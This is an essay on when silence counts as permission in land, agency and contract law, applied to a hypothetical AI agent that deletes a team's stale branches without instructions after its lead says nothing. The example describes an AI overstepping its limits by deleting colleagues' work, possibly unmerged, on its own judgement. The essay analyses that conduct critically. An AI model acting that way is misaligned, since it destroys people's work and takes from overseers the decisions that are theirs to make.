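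Nobody can use prescription to show that the software team lead's silence gave the agent permission, because prescription applies only to use without permission. Suppose the lead had written "fine for now" after the second release. The agent could then have deleted stale branches until the lead changed their mind, but in land law a practice that began with permission could never become a right. If the lead said nothing, the law of prescription would treat every deletion as unauthorized for twenty years, and only then would there be a right.

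### Two signs and a fish and chip shop

An owner who doesn't want to give permission can object instead, and little is needed for an objection to count. Trevor and Elizabeth Winterburn ran a fish and chip shop in Keighley, West Yorkshire, beside the entrance to a Conservative club's car park. From the late 1980s until 2012, customers parked there while buying food, and suppliers parked there up to nine times a week. Until 2007 a sign on the wall said that the car park was private and only for the club's patrons, and there was another sign in the club's window. Customers and suppliers ignored both. The club's steward complained about twelve to fifteen times over seven years, but the entrance stayed open until a new tenant blocked it in 2012. The Winterburns then claimed a right to park.

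The Winterburns lost in the Court of Appeal in *Winterburn & Anor v Bennett & Anor* (2016). Nobody had used violence, but "without force" also excludes use that continues despite the owner's protest. The Winterburns' barrister argued that an owner has to keep up a protest in proportion to the problem. The judges thought that two clear, visible signs were enough. The club didn't have to put up a barrier or go to court, as the New Law Journal's *Easement* (2016) noted. In *Winterburn and Another v Bennett and Another*, Lord Justice David Richards called a sign a "peaceful and inexpensive means" of telling people to keep off, and didn't see why anyone should gain rights by ignoring it.

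A sign can also count as an objection even if someone tears it down. In an earlier case that the Court of Appeal followed, landowners kept putting up signs and some locals kept tearing them down, so other people never saw them. The landowners had still done enough, because the test is whether the owner gave reasonable notice. A badly placed sign might not have met that test.

But an objection covers only the use it mentions. At the previous stage of the car park case, *Bennett v Winterburn*, Judge Purle (2015) decided that the signs hadn't prevented the shop from gaining a right of access on foot, because they dealt only with parking. In law, the club had put up with people crossing the same strip of land on foot.

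In *Beresford*, Lord Walker thought it paradoxical that an owner whose "Keep Out" sign everyone ignores should be worse off than one whose sign gives people permission until further notice. Since the Winterburns' case, either sign should protect the owner as long as people can see it.

### People who hold land for the owner

Tenants, caretakers and rent collectors may control a piece of land for decades without the owner interfering. They can't ordinarily gain title that way, because they have the land with the owner's permission and their possession counts as the owner's. The owner's silence is also to be expected, since a landlord has no reason to object to a tenant living in the house.

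To start the clock, someone who took possession under the owner's title must openly reject that title, so that the owner knows there is something to contest. In *Zeller's Lessee v. Eckert* (1846), the US Supreme Court said that the person must clearly and continuously disown the title and claim the land against the owner, and that the owner must learn of it. Otherwise, the court said, owners who reasonably trusted the original arrangement could suffer a gross injustice.

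The House of Lords considered an agent's claim to property in *Lyell v Kennedy* in 1889. Kennedy had collected rents for a woman who died without a will, and he kept collecting them while nobody knew who her heir was. He told people he was acting for the heir. When someone eventually claimed through the heir, Kennedy argued that the property had become his because so much time had passed. He lost because he had received the rents on the heir's behalf, even though the heir had never appointed him.

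One of the exceptions, a rather harsh one, applies to tenants without a written lease. Under English limitation law, time can run in their favour from the last payment of rent, even if they never openly break with the landlord. In *Hayward v Chaloner* (1967), the owners of a small plot had let it to the local rector and stopped collecting the rent in 1942, apparently out of loyalty to the church. The Court of Appeal held that they had lost ownership of the land.

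The branch-deleting agent is more like Kennedy than like a squatter. It works in the team's repository, through an account the team gave it, for the team's purposes. Even a very long history of deletions would therefore consist of acts done on the team's behalf.

### Ten years and a letter

In England and Wales, a person can largely no longer gain ownership of registered land (land whose owner is recorded by HM Land Registry) just because the owner stayed silent. Under the old rules, twelve years of adverse possession were enough, even if the owner never heard about it. The Land Registration Act 2002 changed this, and the UK Supreme Court described the new system in *Brown v Ridley and another* (2025).

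The passage of time alone no longer ends an owner's title. After ten years of adverse possession, a squatter may apply to become the registered owner, and the Land Registry writes to the existing owner, who has about three months to respond. If the owner doesn't respond, the squatter gets the land. *About time*, from St John's Chambers, explains that the owner can keep the land by serving a counter notice, unless certain conditions apply. An owner who succeeds still has to deal with the squatter, who can apply again after two more years in possession and will then usually succeed.

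Simmons's test for tacit consent required a clear occasion to object, a known deadline and a reasonably easy way of objecting. Ten years of silence provide none of these, but the Land Registry's letter provides all three if it reaches the owner. It might not if the owner has moved without updating the address on the register. But an owner who receives the letter and doesn't answer is in a quite different position from one who never noticed that a fence was in the wrong place.

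Three exceptions let a squatter succeed despite the owner's objection. The first covers squatters who can rely on estoppel because of what the owner led them to believe. The second covers people who are entitled to the land for some other reason, such as a buyer who has paid in full but isn't yet on the register. The third covers honest mistakes about boundaries, and it is the only one in which the claim rests mainly on the ten years of possession.

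*Brown v Ridley* concerned the boundary exception. Mr and Mrs Ridley bought a house in Consett, County Durham, in 2004. According to the UK Supreme Court's case summary, a previous owner had misplaced a fence and hedge, enclosing a strip of the land next door. The Ridleys used the strip as garden and later built part of a new house on it. They reasonably believed it was theirs until February 2018, when their planning application turned up evidence that it wasn't. They applied for title to the strip in December 2019, and their neighbour, Mr Brown, objected.

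The Act requires the applicant to have reasonably believed, for at least ten years, that they owned the land. It also refers to a period "ending on the date of the application", which could mean either the years of belief or the whole time in possession. Mr Brown argued that the belief had to last until the application. The Ridleys argued that any ten years of belief during their possession were enough, and they had nearly fourteen. The court agreed with the Ridleys. Most people apply only after they discover the mistake, and they then need time to get a surveyor, take legal advice and prepare the application, so hardly anyone could have used the exception on Mr Brown's reading. The judges also thought that the Ridleys' reading fitted the wording better.

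A squatter's honesty therefore matters in a boundary dispute, though not in a case like Sunningwell or a claim to a right of way. A squatter who knows the land belongs to someone else can still get it if the owner ignores the letter, but will usually lose if the owner answers. The Act didn't apply this procedure to rights of way or parking, so the Winterburns could rely on twenty years of use even though nobody had sent the club a formal notice.

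### Does the law reward wrongdoing?

The official report behind the 2002 Act gave two main reasons for keeping adverse possession. The law should protect people from stale claims and encourage owners to enforce their rights promptly, and land becomes impossible to sell if its occupier and its owner on paper remain different people for ever. Lawyers also point to reliance. The Stinsons lived for more than twenty years in a house they could reach only by that lane, and a later owner who looked at the land could have seen them using it.

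The argument for settling old claims is strongest where the evidence is poor. The Stinsons' trial in 2001 depended partly on what witnesses remembered about traffic around 1940. The argument is weaker when a register already shows who owns the land, though a register may not settle the exact line of a boundary. The rule does encourage owners to look after their land, but it also gives them a reason to stop children playing on it. The reliance argument is persuasive for the Stinsons and the Ridleys, who made honest mistakes, but less so for someone who moved in knowing whose land it was.

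The obvious complaint about that last kind of case is that the law turns a thief into an owner. American courts have become more reluctant to help people who knew they were trespassing, and a few states require good faith. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights voted only ten to seven to accept the old English rules, under which a registered owner could lose land without notice.

The legal philosopher Larissa Katz thinks adverse possession resembles a bloodless coup, not theft. A thief relies on force or stealth and doesn't claim to be the rightful owner, while an adverse possessor takes charge openly and asks everyone to accept it. People who seize power in a coup break the law, but once they are effectively in control, others have good reason to treat them as the government, because a country needs someone who can settle disputes. Land needs someone in charge for the same reason. If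 the owner has stopped exercising any authority over it and the law won't recognize the squatter's, nobody can decide what happens there. On this view, the law makes the squatter the owner so that someone has that authority, whether or not the squatter deserves it.

Katz therefore prefers an older test, which survives in parts of Canada. Under it, squatters succeed only if their use of the land conflicts with the owner's plans. If a developer leaves a site empty to build on it later, a squatter who only grazes a horse there would fail the test, because grazing doesn't conflict with that plan.

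Katz's argument explains quite well why permission defeats a claim, since someone who asks the owner for permission accepts that the owner is in charge. It works best for land that the owner has effectively given up. It works much less well for Sunningwell, where the church board was plainly in charge and wanted to build houses, and the villagers had no wish to run the field. It also doesn't show that the squatter did nothing wrong, just as recognizing a new government doesn't excuse the coup. It is also hard to call the owner's position vacant when the registered owner answers the Land Registry's letter, and the squatter then usually gets nothing, however long the owner had been silent.

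## When does a principal's silence give an agent authority?

The law of agency covers people who act on someone else's behalf, so it is the closest legal match to the branch-deleting agent and its silent team lead. An employer who knowingly tolerates what a clerk does has often given the clerk permission to continue. Silence can authorize future acts much sooner than it can under land law, where tolerating a trespasser doesn't count as permission. However, the principal can withdraw that authority at any time.

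### What the agent could reasonably believe

American courts often rely on the Restatement of Agency, a summary of case law from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under Section 2.01 of the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, in accordance with the principal's "manifestations to the agent". Those can be words or conduct.

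A lead who privately likes the deletions but has never shown it therefore hasn't authorized them. Knowing that most teams like a tidy repository isn't enough either, because this lead may never have said or done anything to suggest the same preference. The agent's belief also has to be reasonable when it acts, so it can't simply carry that belief over from the fortieth release to the forty-first. If it can see that one branch now holds unmerged work, it has to take that into account.

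Under section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an agent's authority extends to acts that the principal's words or conduct imply, and to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's goals. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the principal, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. The branch agent's job is to prepare releases, and a release can go out with every stale branch still in place. Deleting the branches therefore isn't necessary, and it is hard to call it incidental when they are other people's work. So the agent's case for having authority depends on the lead's silence.

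Under a comment on section 1.03, silence counts as a manifestation if, in all the circumstances, a reasonable person would speak up to correct what others will infer from it. Justice Rodriguez quoted this comment in *Panamerican Operating, Inc., a Texas Corporation v. Maud Smith Estate* (2013), a case about an oil lease. Under a comment on section 2.02, it matters, in judging whether the agent understood the principal reasonably, if the principal knew that the agent had done similar things before and went along with them. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the third Restatement, quotes that comment in *Ratification*.

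This test is looser than Simmons's because it doesn't require anyone to ask the lead a question or set a deadline for objections. If the lead clearly reads every log and would be expected to complain about unwanted deletions, the agent may reasonably conclude from the lead's silence that the lead wants the deletions. Under the Restatement, that reasonable conclusion gives the agent authority.

The test is still hard for the branch agent to pass. The agent needs some reason to think that the lead knows what it has been doing. The lead who wrote back to correct a typo in the twelfth log gave it one, but a lead who reads the logs without replying does not. The lead also has to realize that the agent will draw conclusions from silence. Employers know that a clerk who hears no complaint will assume all is well, but a lead who thinks of the agent as a clever script may not realize that it does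 the same with unanswered logs.

### Bostwick's letters

Frederick Bronson of New York, the executor of an estate, sold a large amount of its land in Wisconsin through William Bostwick of Galena, Illinois. Bronson's draft contracts carried a note that Bostwick could accept the first payment but buyers had to make all later ones to Bronson in New York. In March 1865 some buyers paid Bostwick $1,500 and signed a bond that also made the remaining instalments payable in New York. They nevertheless paid the next two, of $825.36 and $980, to Bostwick, who became insolvent in December 1866 without passing the money on. Bronson demanded that the buyers pay again and tried to foreclose.

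The US Supreme Court ruled for the buyers in *Bronson's Executor v. Chappell* in 1871. On paper, Bronson's agent Bostwick could collect only first payments. When Bostwick noticed this restriction on an earlier contract in 1860, he wrote to ask whether Bronson meant to end his agency. Bronson replied that the note was there to stop buyers from claiming that paying Bostwick freed them from the cost of getting the money to New York. The court took this to mean that Bostwick could collect later payments too, as long as the buyer covered that cost, which these buyers had. The court also had thirty-four business letters from Bronson to Bostwick, fourteen of which authorized him to collect other money or acknowledged money he had sent. While Bronson was in Europe, his lawyer wrote Bostwick twenty-one more, twelve of which acknowledged money from him.

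In *Bronson's Executor v. Chappell*, Justice Swayne stated the rule very broadly. Someone who "without objection, suffers another to do acts" on authority supposedly given by him is bound as if he had formally granted that authority. An agent who has done business in some cases may do "like business" in others until the people concerned learn that the principal has revoked or disclaimed the authority.

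Later courts quote that language in cases about silence, but Bronson knew about the collections, took the money and wrote back to say it had arrived. For the lead, the equivalent would have been answering a dozen release logs with "thanks, got the list of deleted branches". The authority was also limited to similar business. Bostwick could collect instalments on the Bronson lands, but it would be hard to argue from this that he could forgive a buyer's debt. Similarly, a history of deleting merged branches would give the branch agent little support for deleting an unmerged one.

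### A chairman who reported afterwards

The leading English case, *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1968), is closer to the branch example because the principal mostly just went along with what its agent did. In 1965 the electronics company Perdio was losing money, and its chairman, Hely-Hutchinson, had personally guaranteed its £50,000 overdraft. Brayhead was taking control of Perdio. Brayhead's chairman, Richards, promised Hely-Hutchinson that Brayhead would protect him against loss on the guarantee and would guarantee any further money he lent Perdio. Richards signed both promises on company letterhead, and there was no evidence that he showed them to Brayhead's board.

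Hely-Hutchinson lent Perdio about £45,000. Within months Perdio was heading for liquidation, and he had to pay £51,000 on his original guarantee. Brayhead refused to reimburse him, arguing that Richards had no authority to make the promises.

Brayhead's board had never appointed Richards managing director, but he had always behaved like one. Several times he had committed the company to a contract and told the board later, and the board had accepted it. The Court of Appeal decided that this gave him actual authority, so Brayhead had to pay. Lord Denning thought the authority came from the board's acquiescence "over many months", and that being chairman wasn't enough by itself.

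The board had known about earlier contracts but not about these two. By accepting the earlier ones, it had therefore authorized similar acts it hadn't heard of, including a large and risky promise to Hely-Hutchinson, who had joined Brayhead's board a few months before. This is about as far as acquiescence goes in these cases, and it is the best precedent for defending the forty-first deletion.

The trial judge had found only apparent authority, which protects outsiders. In *Directors' Authority and the Rule in Turquand's Case*, Jessep agreed on that point and argued that the Court of Appeal had confused two kinds of authority. On this view, implied authority fills in the details of an express appointment, so a man whom nobody had appointed could not have it. Jessep also thought Brayhead should not have had to pay at all, because Hely-Hutchinson was one of its directors and ought to have known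 how far Richards's authority went.

Jessep also pointed to an earlier decision on similar facts. A director called Kapoor had acted as managing director without being appointed, and the board knew. He hired architects, who later sued the company for their fees and won because Kapoor had apparent authority. But Lord Justice Diplock didn't think he had actual authority, which would have required more than "the silent acquiescence of the individual members of the board". The directors would have had to communicate their consent to one another and to Kapoor, by words or conduct.

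The two decisions may be easier to reconcile than Jessep thought. A board that hears a report and moves on without asking questions has arguably communicated something to the person reporting, whereas directors who each happen to know what a colleague is doing have not. On that reading, a lead who discusses the release report with the team but says nothing about the deletions gives the agent a better argument than a lead who has only seen the log. In any case, *Hely-Hutchinson* has lasted, and the Federal Court of Australia followed it in *Cambridge Gulf Holdings NL v CLC Corporation*, a dispute over an executive chairman's authority to make an oral agreement.

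### What makes a series

American courts still repeat a rule from the first Restatement of Agency that a principal's acquiescence in a series of acts "indicates authorization to perform similar acts in the future". The court in *Kansas Educational Ass'n, Etc. v. McMahan* called acquiescence over time perhaps the most satisfactory indirect proof of actual authority. But an agent's long practice alone doesn't prove authority.

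John Holman sold insurance in Texarkana, Arkansas. His written authority from Central Surety let him issue certain bonds, but not fidelity bonds, which insure an employer against theft by an employee. In November 1935 a wholesaler wanted a fidelity bond for a new collector, Roy Waldberg. Holman sent the application and told the wholesaler it was covered from that day. Waldberg worked for a week and then disappeared with several hundred dollars and the wholesaler's car. The letter refusing the bond arrived after he had gone.

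The wholesaler argued that Holman had been giving this kind of temporary cover for ten years and that the insurer's general agent knew it. The Arkansas Supreme Court accepted the first Restatement's rule but ruled against the wholesaler in *Central Surety & Insurance v. O. & S. Wholesale Co* (1937). Holman could name only three fidelity bonds he had arranged for this insurer, and no evidence showed that the general agent knew he had promised immediate cover on any of them. At trial he refused to look in his files for a letter that might have proved it. The court said that acquiescence requires some knowledge of the conduct. The evidence showed that the general agent knew of only one promise, which came after Waldberg's disappearance and involved another insurer, and one instance was "far from" a series.

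The court contrasted this with a fire insurance case from the year before, in which a local agent had for years promised cover from the date of application. The insurer knew this and issued its policies accordingly. It had to pay when two hundred bales of cotton burned before the policy reached the customer. Both agents had regularly exceeded their formal powers, or said they had, but only the fire insurer knew about it.

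Whether a principal's silence gives authority also depends on how often the agent acted and how similar the acts were. *Brientnall v. Peters* (Justice Drew, 1934) concerned a woman who had lent money on mortgages through a man named Hetrick. For about twelve years he had arranged loans and collected interest for her. He had also collected the principal "in some cases", and she had accepted it. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court wouldn't infer a general authority to collect principal from either kind of collection. Past collections of principal have to be frequent and close enough together to support that inference, and there might have been only two, ten or twelve years apart.

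If the principal knows what the agent is doing, a year of silence may be enough. The Supreme Court of California treated a bank's passivity as "tantamount to assent" because the bank had known about certain payments for more than a year before questioning them. For some courts, it is enough that the principal should have known. In *Ocean Acc. & Guarantee Corp., Ltd., v. Denner*, an Oklahoma case, long silence in those circumstances could raise a presumption that the principal had approved.

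A lead who receives every log and opens none might fall under the Oklahoma rule. The rule makes sense when an outsider has relied on the agent and someone has to bear the loss, since the principal was better placed than the outsider to prevent it. It makes much less sense when the agent itself is deciding whether to delete a branch. Perhaps the lead should have read the logs, but the agent isn't entitled to treat the failure to read them as a decision about branches.

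### Authority that protects only outsiders

An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes, because of the principal's words or conduct, that the agent is authorized. The outsider can then hold the principal to the deal even if the agent had no actual authority. The agent can't create apparent authority alone. According to the New York State Bar Association (2020), it has to come from "conduct or words of the principal", and an outsider must make reasonable efforts to find out how far the agent's authority goes.

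DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a man who emailed a railway company offering to buy old railcars for scrap. His address ended in the name of a firm called Recovery Express, which had let him use its office and email system. He took the railcars apart and removed them, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The railway sued Recovery Express and lost. An email address shows some connection with a firm, but it doesn't by itself show authority to make contracts for it. The court pointed out that if it did, even the night watchman could bind the firm to the same contracts as the president.

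In the Texas oil case, PanAmerican had given Robert Wormser, a freelance negotiator, an email address, a desk and a phone line, and had sent him out to negotiate leases. Its president knew he was negotiating with the Maud Smith Estate, which accepted his offer in June 2008. After the price of oil fell, PanAmerican claimed Wormser had never had authority to commit the company. Justice Rodriguez held PanAmerican to the lease because it had known what he was doing and never told the estate about any limit.

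The branch agent's repository account is like the email address: it shows some connection with the team, but not that anyone wanted branches deleted.

Even when an agent has apparent authority, that doesn't excuse it to its principal for exceeding its actual authority. In Lord Denning's example, a board has privately limited its managing director's purchases to £500. If the director orders £1,000 worth of goods, a seller who doesn't know about the limit can make the company pay, but the director has still broken the limit and may have to answer for it. Similarly, suppose the branch agent has asked an outside hosting company to delete old backups after every release, and the team has always paid the bill. The hosting company may be safe in carrying out the next request, but that doesn't settle whether the agent may make it.

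### Accepting an act afterwards

Ratification lets a principal adopt an act that was unauthorized when the agent did it. The law then treats the act as if it had been authorized from the start. DeMott explains that ratification requires the principal to know all the material facts, and that it must be clear which act the principal is accepting.

Colorado judges applied this to a client whose lawyer had settled his car accident claim for $25,000 without permission and kept the money. The client then claimed $25,000 from a state fund for victims of dishonest lawyers and was paid in full. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had accepted the settlement by taking the fund's money. The court refused to assume so, because the paperwork he signed for the fund included nothing about approving what the lawyer did.

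A principal's silence can ratify an agent's unauthorized act, but only under strict conditions. PanAmerican ratified Wormser's lease by keeping it for about three months, with full knowledge of how he had got it, while the company waited to see what oil would be worth. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, is stricter and requires a "conscious and affirmative decision". Legal systems differ on how to treat a principal who doesn't answer. In Germany, an outsider can ask the principal whether a contract stands, and no answer within two weeks counts as a refusal. DeMott notes that an early version of the Principles of European Contract Law counted silence as acceptance, but a later version reversed this.

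PanAmerican's silence suggested consent because the company could have returned the lease. If an agent deletes the only copy of something, a team lead who learns about it afterward has little to gain by objecting, except to prevent another deletion. Similarly, under the Restatement, if an agent lends out the principal's money without permission and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal may file a claim in the bankruptcy without forgiving the agent. People often make the best of what an agent has done, but that doesn't mean they would have agreed to it.

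Ratifying one act doesn't authorize the next, because ratification concerns only what has already happened. Several ratifications can authorize future acts if together they give the agent reason to believe that the principal wants the practice to continue. Richards got his authority more or less this way. He acted and then told the board, the board accepted what he had done, and eventually nobody expected him to ask first. The agent's argument is strongest if the principal knew the facts each time, the acts were alike and fairly close together, and the principal could still have undone them. It is weak if the principal accepted the acts only to limit the damage.

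| | What it depends on | Whom it protects | Does it cover the next act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied actual authority | The agent's reasonable belief, based on the principal's conduct | The agent and outsiders | Yes, if the act is similar and nothing important has changed |
| Apparent authority | An outsider's reasonable belief, based on the principal's conduct | Outsiders | Only in favour of outsiders who still reasonably believe it |
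| Ratification | The principal's informed acceptance of a past act | Outsiders, and usually the agent | No, unless repeated acceptance has created actual authority |

### What the agent has to tell the principal

An agent has a duty to stay within its actual authority, and exceeding it by honest mistake is still a breach. The agent also has a duty to keep the principal informed. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement, which requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that are material to the agent's duties. In a dispute over whether the agent disclosed enough, the agent has to prove that it did.

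An agent's failure to properly disclose an act is a strong reason to discount the principal's silence about it. The agent was supposed to speak first, and its failure to do so may be why nobody objected. It would be odd to let the agent benefit from that. Holman's ten years of promises were worthless as evidence partly because he couldn't show that he had told anyone about them.

A log entry may not give the lead enough information for silence to count as permission. From a list of branch names, the lead can't tell which branches hold unmerged work, or that the agent chose to delete them without instructions. One message plainly stating both of these material facts would support the agent's claim to permission more than another forty logs, provided the lead read it.

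The Restatement's rule on conflicts of interest is a useful model here, although the branch agent has no obvious conflict. An agent needs the principal's consent to do something that would otherwise be disloyal. To get that consent, the agent must act in good faith and disclose every material fact, unless the principal already knows it or doesn't want to know it. The principal can consent to one transaction or to a type of transaction likely to come up in the ordinary course of the work, but needs to know what acts the consent covers.

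Kolt notes that an agent may have to ask for clarification when its instructions are unclear, but that too many questions defeat the purpose of having an agent. The forty-first release seems an easy case for asking, because a wrong guess could destroy a colleague's work.

### Taking authority away

A principal can revoke actual authority at any time, even after promising not to. Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, so one message from the lead would cancel any authority that the earlier silences had created. Land law differs most on this point, because a neighbour who has completed twenty years of use can ignore the owner's objection. The main exception is for powers that someone holds for their own protection, such as a lender's power to sell property that secures a loan, and an agent that tidies a repository for the team holds no such power.

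Authority can also end even if the principal says nothing. Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree. Such a change could be unmerged work in a branch, a new lead, or a colleague's message that they are keeping half-finished work in old branches. Apparent authority can last longer because outsiders may not know about the change.

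The question is harder when a principal gives a clear instruction and then tolerates the opposite. Bronson's written restriction didn't protect him, because he had explained it away in a letter and kept accepting the money. But an agent who disobeys a plain instruction will struggle to show that it reasonably believed the principal had changed their mind. If the lead says "leave the branches alone" and doesn't comment when the agent deletes ten more, the lead most likely assumed the agent had obeyed and so stopped checking.

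### Can software be an agent?

All the agents in these cases were human, and under the Restatement software can't be an agent. A comment on section 1.04 treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott, writing in 2006, compared them to typewriters, calculators and fax machines. A program can't hold rights or owe duties, so if it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty machine. The user can't argue that the program went on a "frolic", as an employer sometimes can about an employee.

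But the comment qualifies this with the words "at present", and Kolt notes that it cites only one article in support and none of the earlier scholarship on the other side. Kolt still regards the comment's position as the apparent consensus, with a substantial number of scholars on each side. One suggested compromise is that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, disagrees. He thinks agency law stops being useful just when systems become most autonomous, because it presumes that the system itself can be responsible.

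Most of the recent work tries to use agency law without pretending that software is a person. Kolt uses it to analyse problems such as hidden information and unclear authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) treats it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and looks for ways to implement that specification in software, such as limiting what an agent can do through the interfaces it uses. An earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), found that both law and computer science handle incomplete instructions well, but that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to outsiders. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that apparent authority already makes businesses responsible for what their customer service bots promise, and that this doesn't require treating the bots as legal persons.

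*AI Agents are not ready* is more sceptical, arguing that AI agents can't yet fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that the threat of liability doesn't deter them. This is a serious objection to relying on the law to control AI agents. An employee has a reason to ask before acting because they may lose their job or have to pay damages if they exceed their authority, but software has nothing comparable to lose.

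This objection is weaker against borrowing the rules about authority, which determine when an act is permitted and don't depend on punishment. Section 2.02 mostly relies on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have concluded from the same information. A developer can apply that test to a log of what the agent saw, even though it is disputed whether a model "believes" anything. The duty to inform is harder to apply to AI agents because, as Kolt says, it is unclear what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". But the branch agent could at least report whatever it had checked about each branch.

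If the software is only a tool, the deletions are the acts of whoever runs the agent. The question about silence is then whether the rest of the team, by saying nothing, authorized that person to let the agent delete their branches.

It also matters whose silence it is. *AI Agents are not ready* notes that model trainers, hosting companies, application developers and users all shape what an agent does, whereas agency law assumes one principal and one agent. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, thinks existing agency law can't handle these hidden influences, but would adapt it rather than abandon it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that this would include changing duties such as loyalty to account for those influences. For the branches, only the silence of the lead, or of anyone else entitled to instruct the agent, matters. The company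 that trained the model hasn't objected to any of the forty deletions either, but nobody would take its silence as permission.

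## When does tolerating conduct change what a contract allows?

An employer's silence can give an agent authority fairly easily, partly because the employer can withdraw that authority at any time. A contract binds both sides, so courts are much more reluctant to find that someone made one by staying silent. They are more willing to let silence change how an existing contract works, especially if one side has repeatedly tolerated something the contract doesn't allow.

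### A horse and a bean crop

Paul Felthouse thought he had agreed to buy his nephew's horse for £30. The nephew thought the price was 30 guineas, or £31 10s. Felthouse wrote to suggest splitting the difference, and added that "if I hear no more about him" he would consider the horse his at £30 15s. The nephew didn't reply, but he told his auctioneer, Bindley, not to sell the horse. Bindley sold it by mistake, and Felthouse sued him.

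To win, Felthouse had to show that he already owned the horse. He lost in 1862 because, as Australian Contract Law's *Felthouse v Bindley* explains, he couldn't impose a sale on his nephew. The nephew seems to have been happy to sell, but he hadn't told his uncle so and had no duty to answer the letter. In Simmons's boardroom, silence meant yes because the directors already shared a way of making decisions, whereas Felthouse made up a rule and applied it to someone who had never agreed to it. An agent that ended each release log with "no reply means I may do this again" would be doing the same as Felthouse.

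American courts start from the same rule but recognize exceptions. The Idaho Court of Appeals' *Vogt v. Madden* (1985) quotes three of them from section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. Silence can accept an offer if:

- someone takes the benefit of services they could have refused, with reason to know that the other person expected payment;
- the person making the offer has said or implied that silence will do, and the silent person intends to accept;
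- earlier dealings, or something else, make it reasonable to expect the silent person to speak up if they don't want the deal.

*Exceptions* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) illustrates the services rule with a carpenter who passes a house with a collapsing porch. If the owner watches him mend it, knowing that he expects to be paid, the owner can't then refuse to pay. This only settles who pays for work already done, so it wouldn't allow the carpenter to come back next week and rebuild the garage. The rule about invited silence might have helped Felthouse, whose nephew apparently did mean to accept. It is less useful to someone deciding beforehand whether to act, who usually can't tell what the silent person intends.

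In *Vogt v. Madden*, the parties' earlier dealings determined whether silence counted as acceptance. Harold Vogt farmed seventy acres for Bob and Neva Madden and split the profits with them, under separate agreements with Bob Madden for 1979 and 1980. The wheat made no profit in either year, so Vogt told Madden that he planned to grow beans in 1981. By Vogt's own account, Madden didn't object but never said "go ahead" either. Madden then leased the land to someone else. A jury awarded Vogt the $16,540 he said he would have made from the beans, but the appeals court overturned the award. The two men had expressly agreed to both earlier deals, so Vogt had no reason to think that silence meant agreement this time.

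A history of express approvals can therefore make later silence weaker evidence of permission. If the branch-deleting agent had asked before each of its first ten clean-ups and been told yes each time, silence after an eleventh request would look more like a missing answer than approval.

### Two price rises in Hawaii

The way two parties carry out a contract can show what they meant by it. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted for sales of goods and other commercial dealings, calls this a course of performance. Under section 1-303, as given in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, the agreement has to involve repeated occasions for one party to perform. The other party has to know the nature of that performance, have an opportunity to object, and accept it or let it pass without objection. One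 occasion isn't enough, according to the official comments in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*.

Courts first try to read the written terms and the conduct as consistent. If they can't reasonably do that, the written terms take priority, followed by course of performance, then how the parties behaved under earlier contracts, and then ordinary practice in the trade.

In *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981), the Ninth Circuit considered how far conduct can change what a written term allows. Nanakuli, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, bought its asphalt from Shell under a 1969 contract that set the price at "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". When Shell raised its prices in 1970 and 1971, it let Nanakuli keep paying the old price for a few months on asphalt already committed to jobs. In January 1974, Shell raised the price from $44 to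 $76 and refused to hold the old price for 7,200 tons. A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but the Ninth Circuit restored it.

Shell said it had merely waived the price term twice, as a favour. The appeal judges thought the jury could reasonably see the two occasions as evidence of what the term meant. Prices had risen only twice under that contract before 1974, and Shell had protected Nanakuli both times. There was also overwhelming evidence that suppliers to Oahu's pavers routinely gave this protection, because government customers wouldn't let pavers pass on a price rise. The posted price still applied to everything else, and the judges would let a practice create an exception to a written term but not cancel the term altogether.

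I doubt that two favours would have been enough without the evidence about the trade. But the distinction between an exception and a cancellation is useful for the branches. Suppose the team's written rules say that a branch's author decides when to delete it. A habit of deleting branches whose authors have left the company might be an exception to that rule, but a habit of deleting every stale branch would nearly cancel it.

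### Waiving a term and bringing it back

The effect of conduct depends on whether it shows what a term means or only waives the term. If holding the old price was part of the deal, Shell couldn't stop doing so on its own, but if it was a waiver, Shell could have gone back to the posted price by giving notice. Under the official comments, waiver is preferred in doubtful cases when that is needed to keep commercial contracts flexible and avoid surprises. Land law had the same problem with owners losing rights through kindness. Waiver avoids it in contracts by letting a seller be lenient without permanently changing the terms.

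Section 2-209 of the Code (New York State Senate, *Modification, Rescission and Waiver*) lets a party withdraw a waiver that affects future performance by giving reasonable notice that it will insist on strict performance. The other side must receive the notice. The party can't withdraw the waiver if the other side has materially changed its position in reliance on it and withdrawal would be unjust.

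Suppose a contract requires a buyer to pay on the first of each month, but the buyer has paid on the tenth for a year and the seller has never complained. If the thirteenth payment also came on the tenth and the seller cancelled the contract without warning, the seller would have a weak case. It could instead give written notice that, starting with the fifteenth payment, the money must arrive on the first. If the buyer had meanwhile agreed to bill its own customers later, and couldn't change that until the end of the year, the seller might have to wait until then to enforce the original date. The law firm Benesch warns that repeated tolerance can weaken even carefully drafted contract terms, so a seller who cares about the date should send the notice early.

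The seller has accepted late payments for a year, but each was for the full amount. If the buyer starts paying only 90% of the bill on the tenth, it can't use that history to defend the shortfall.

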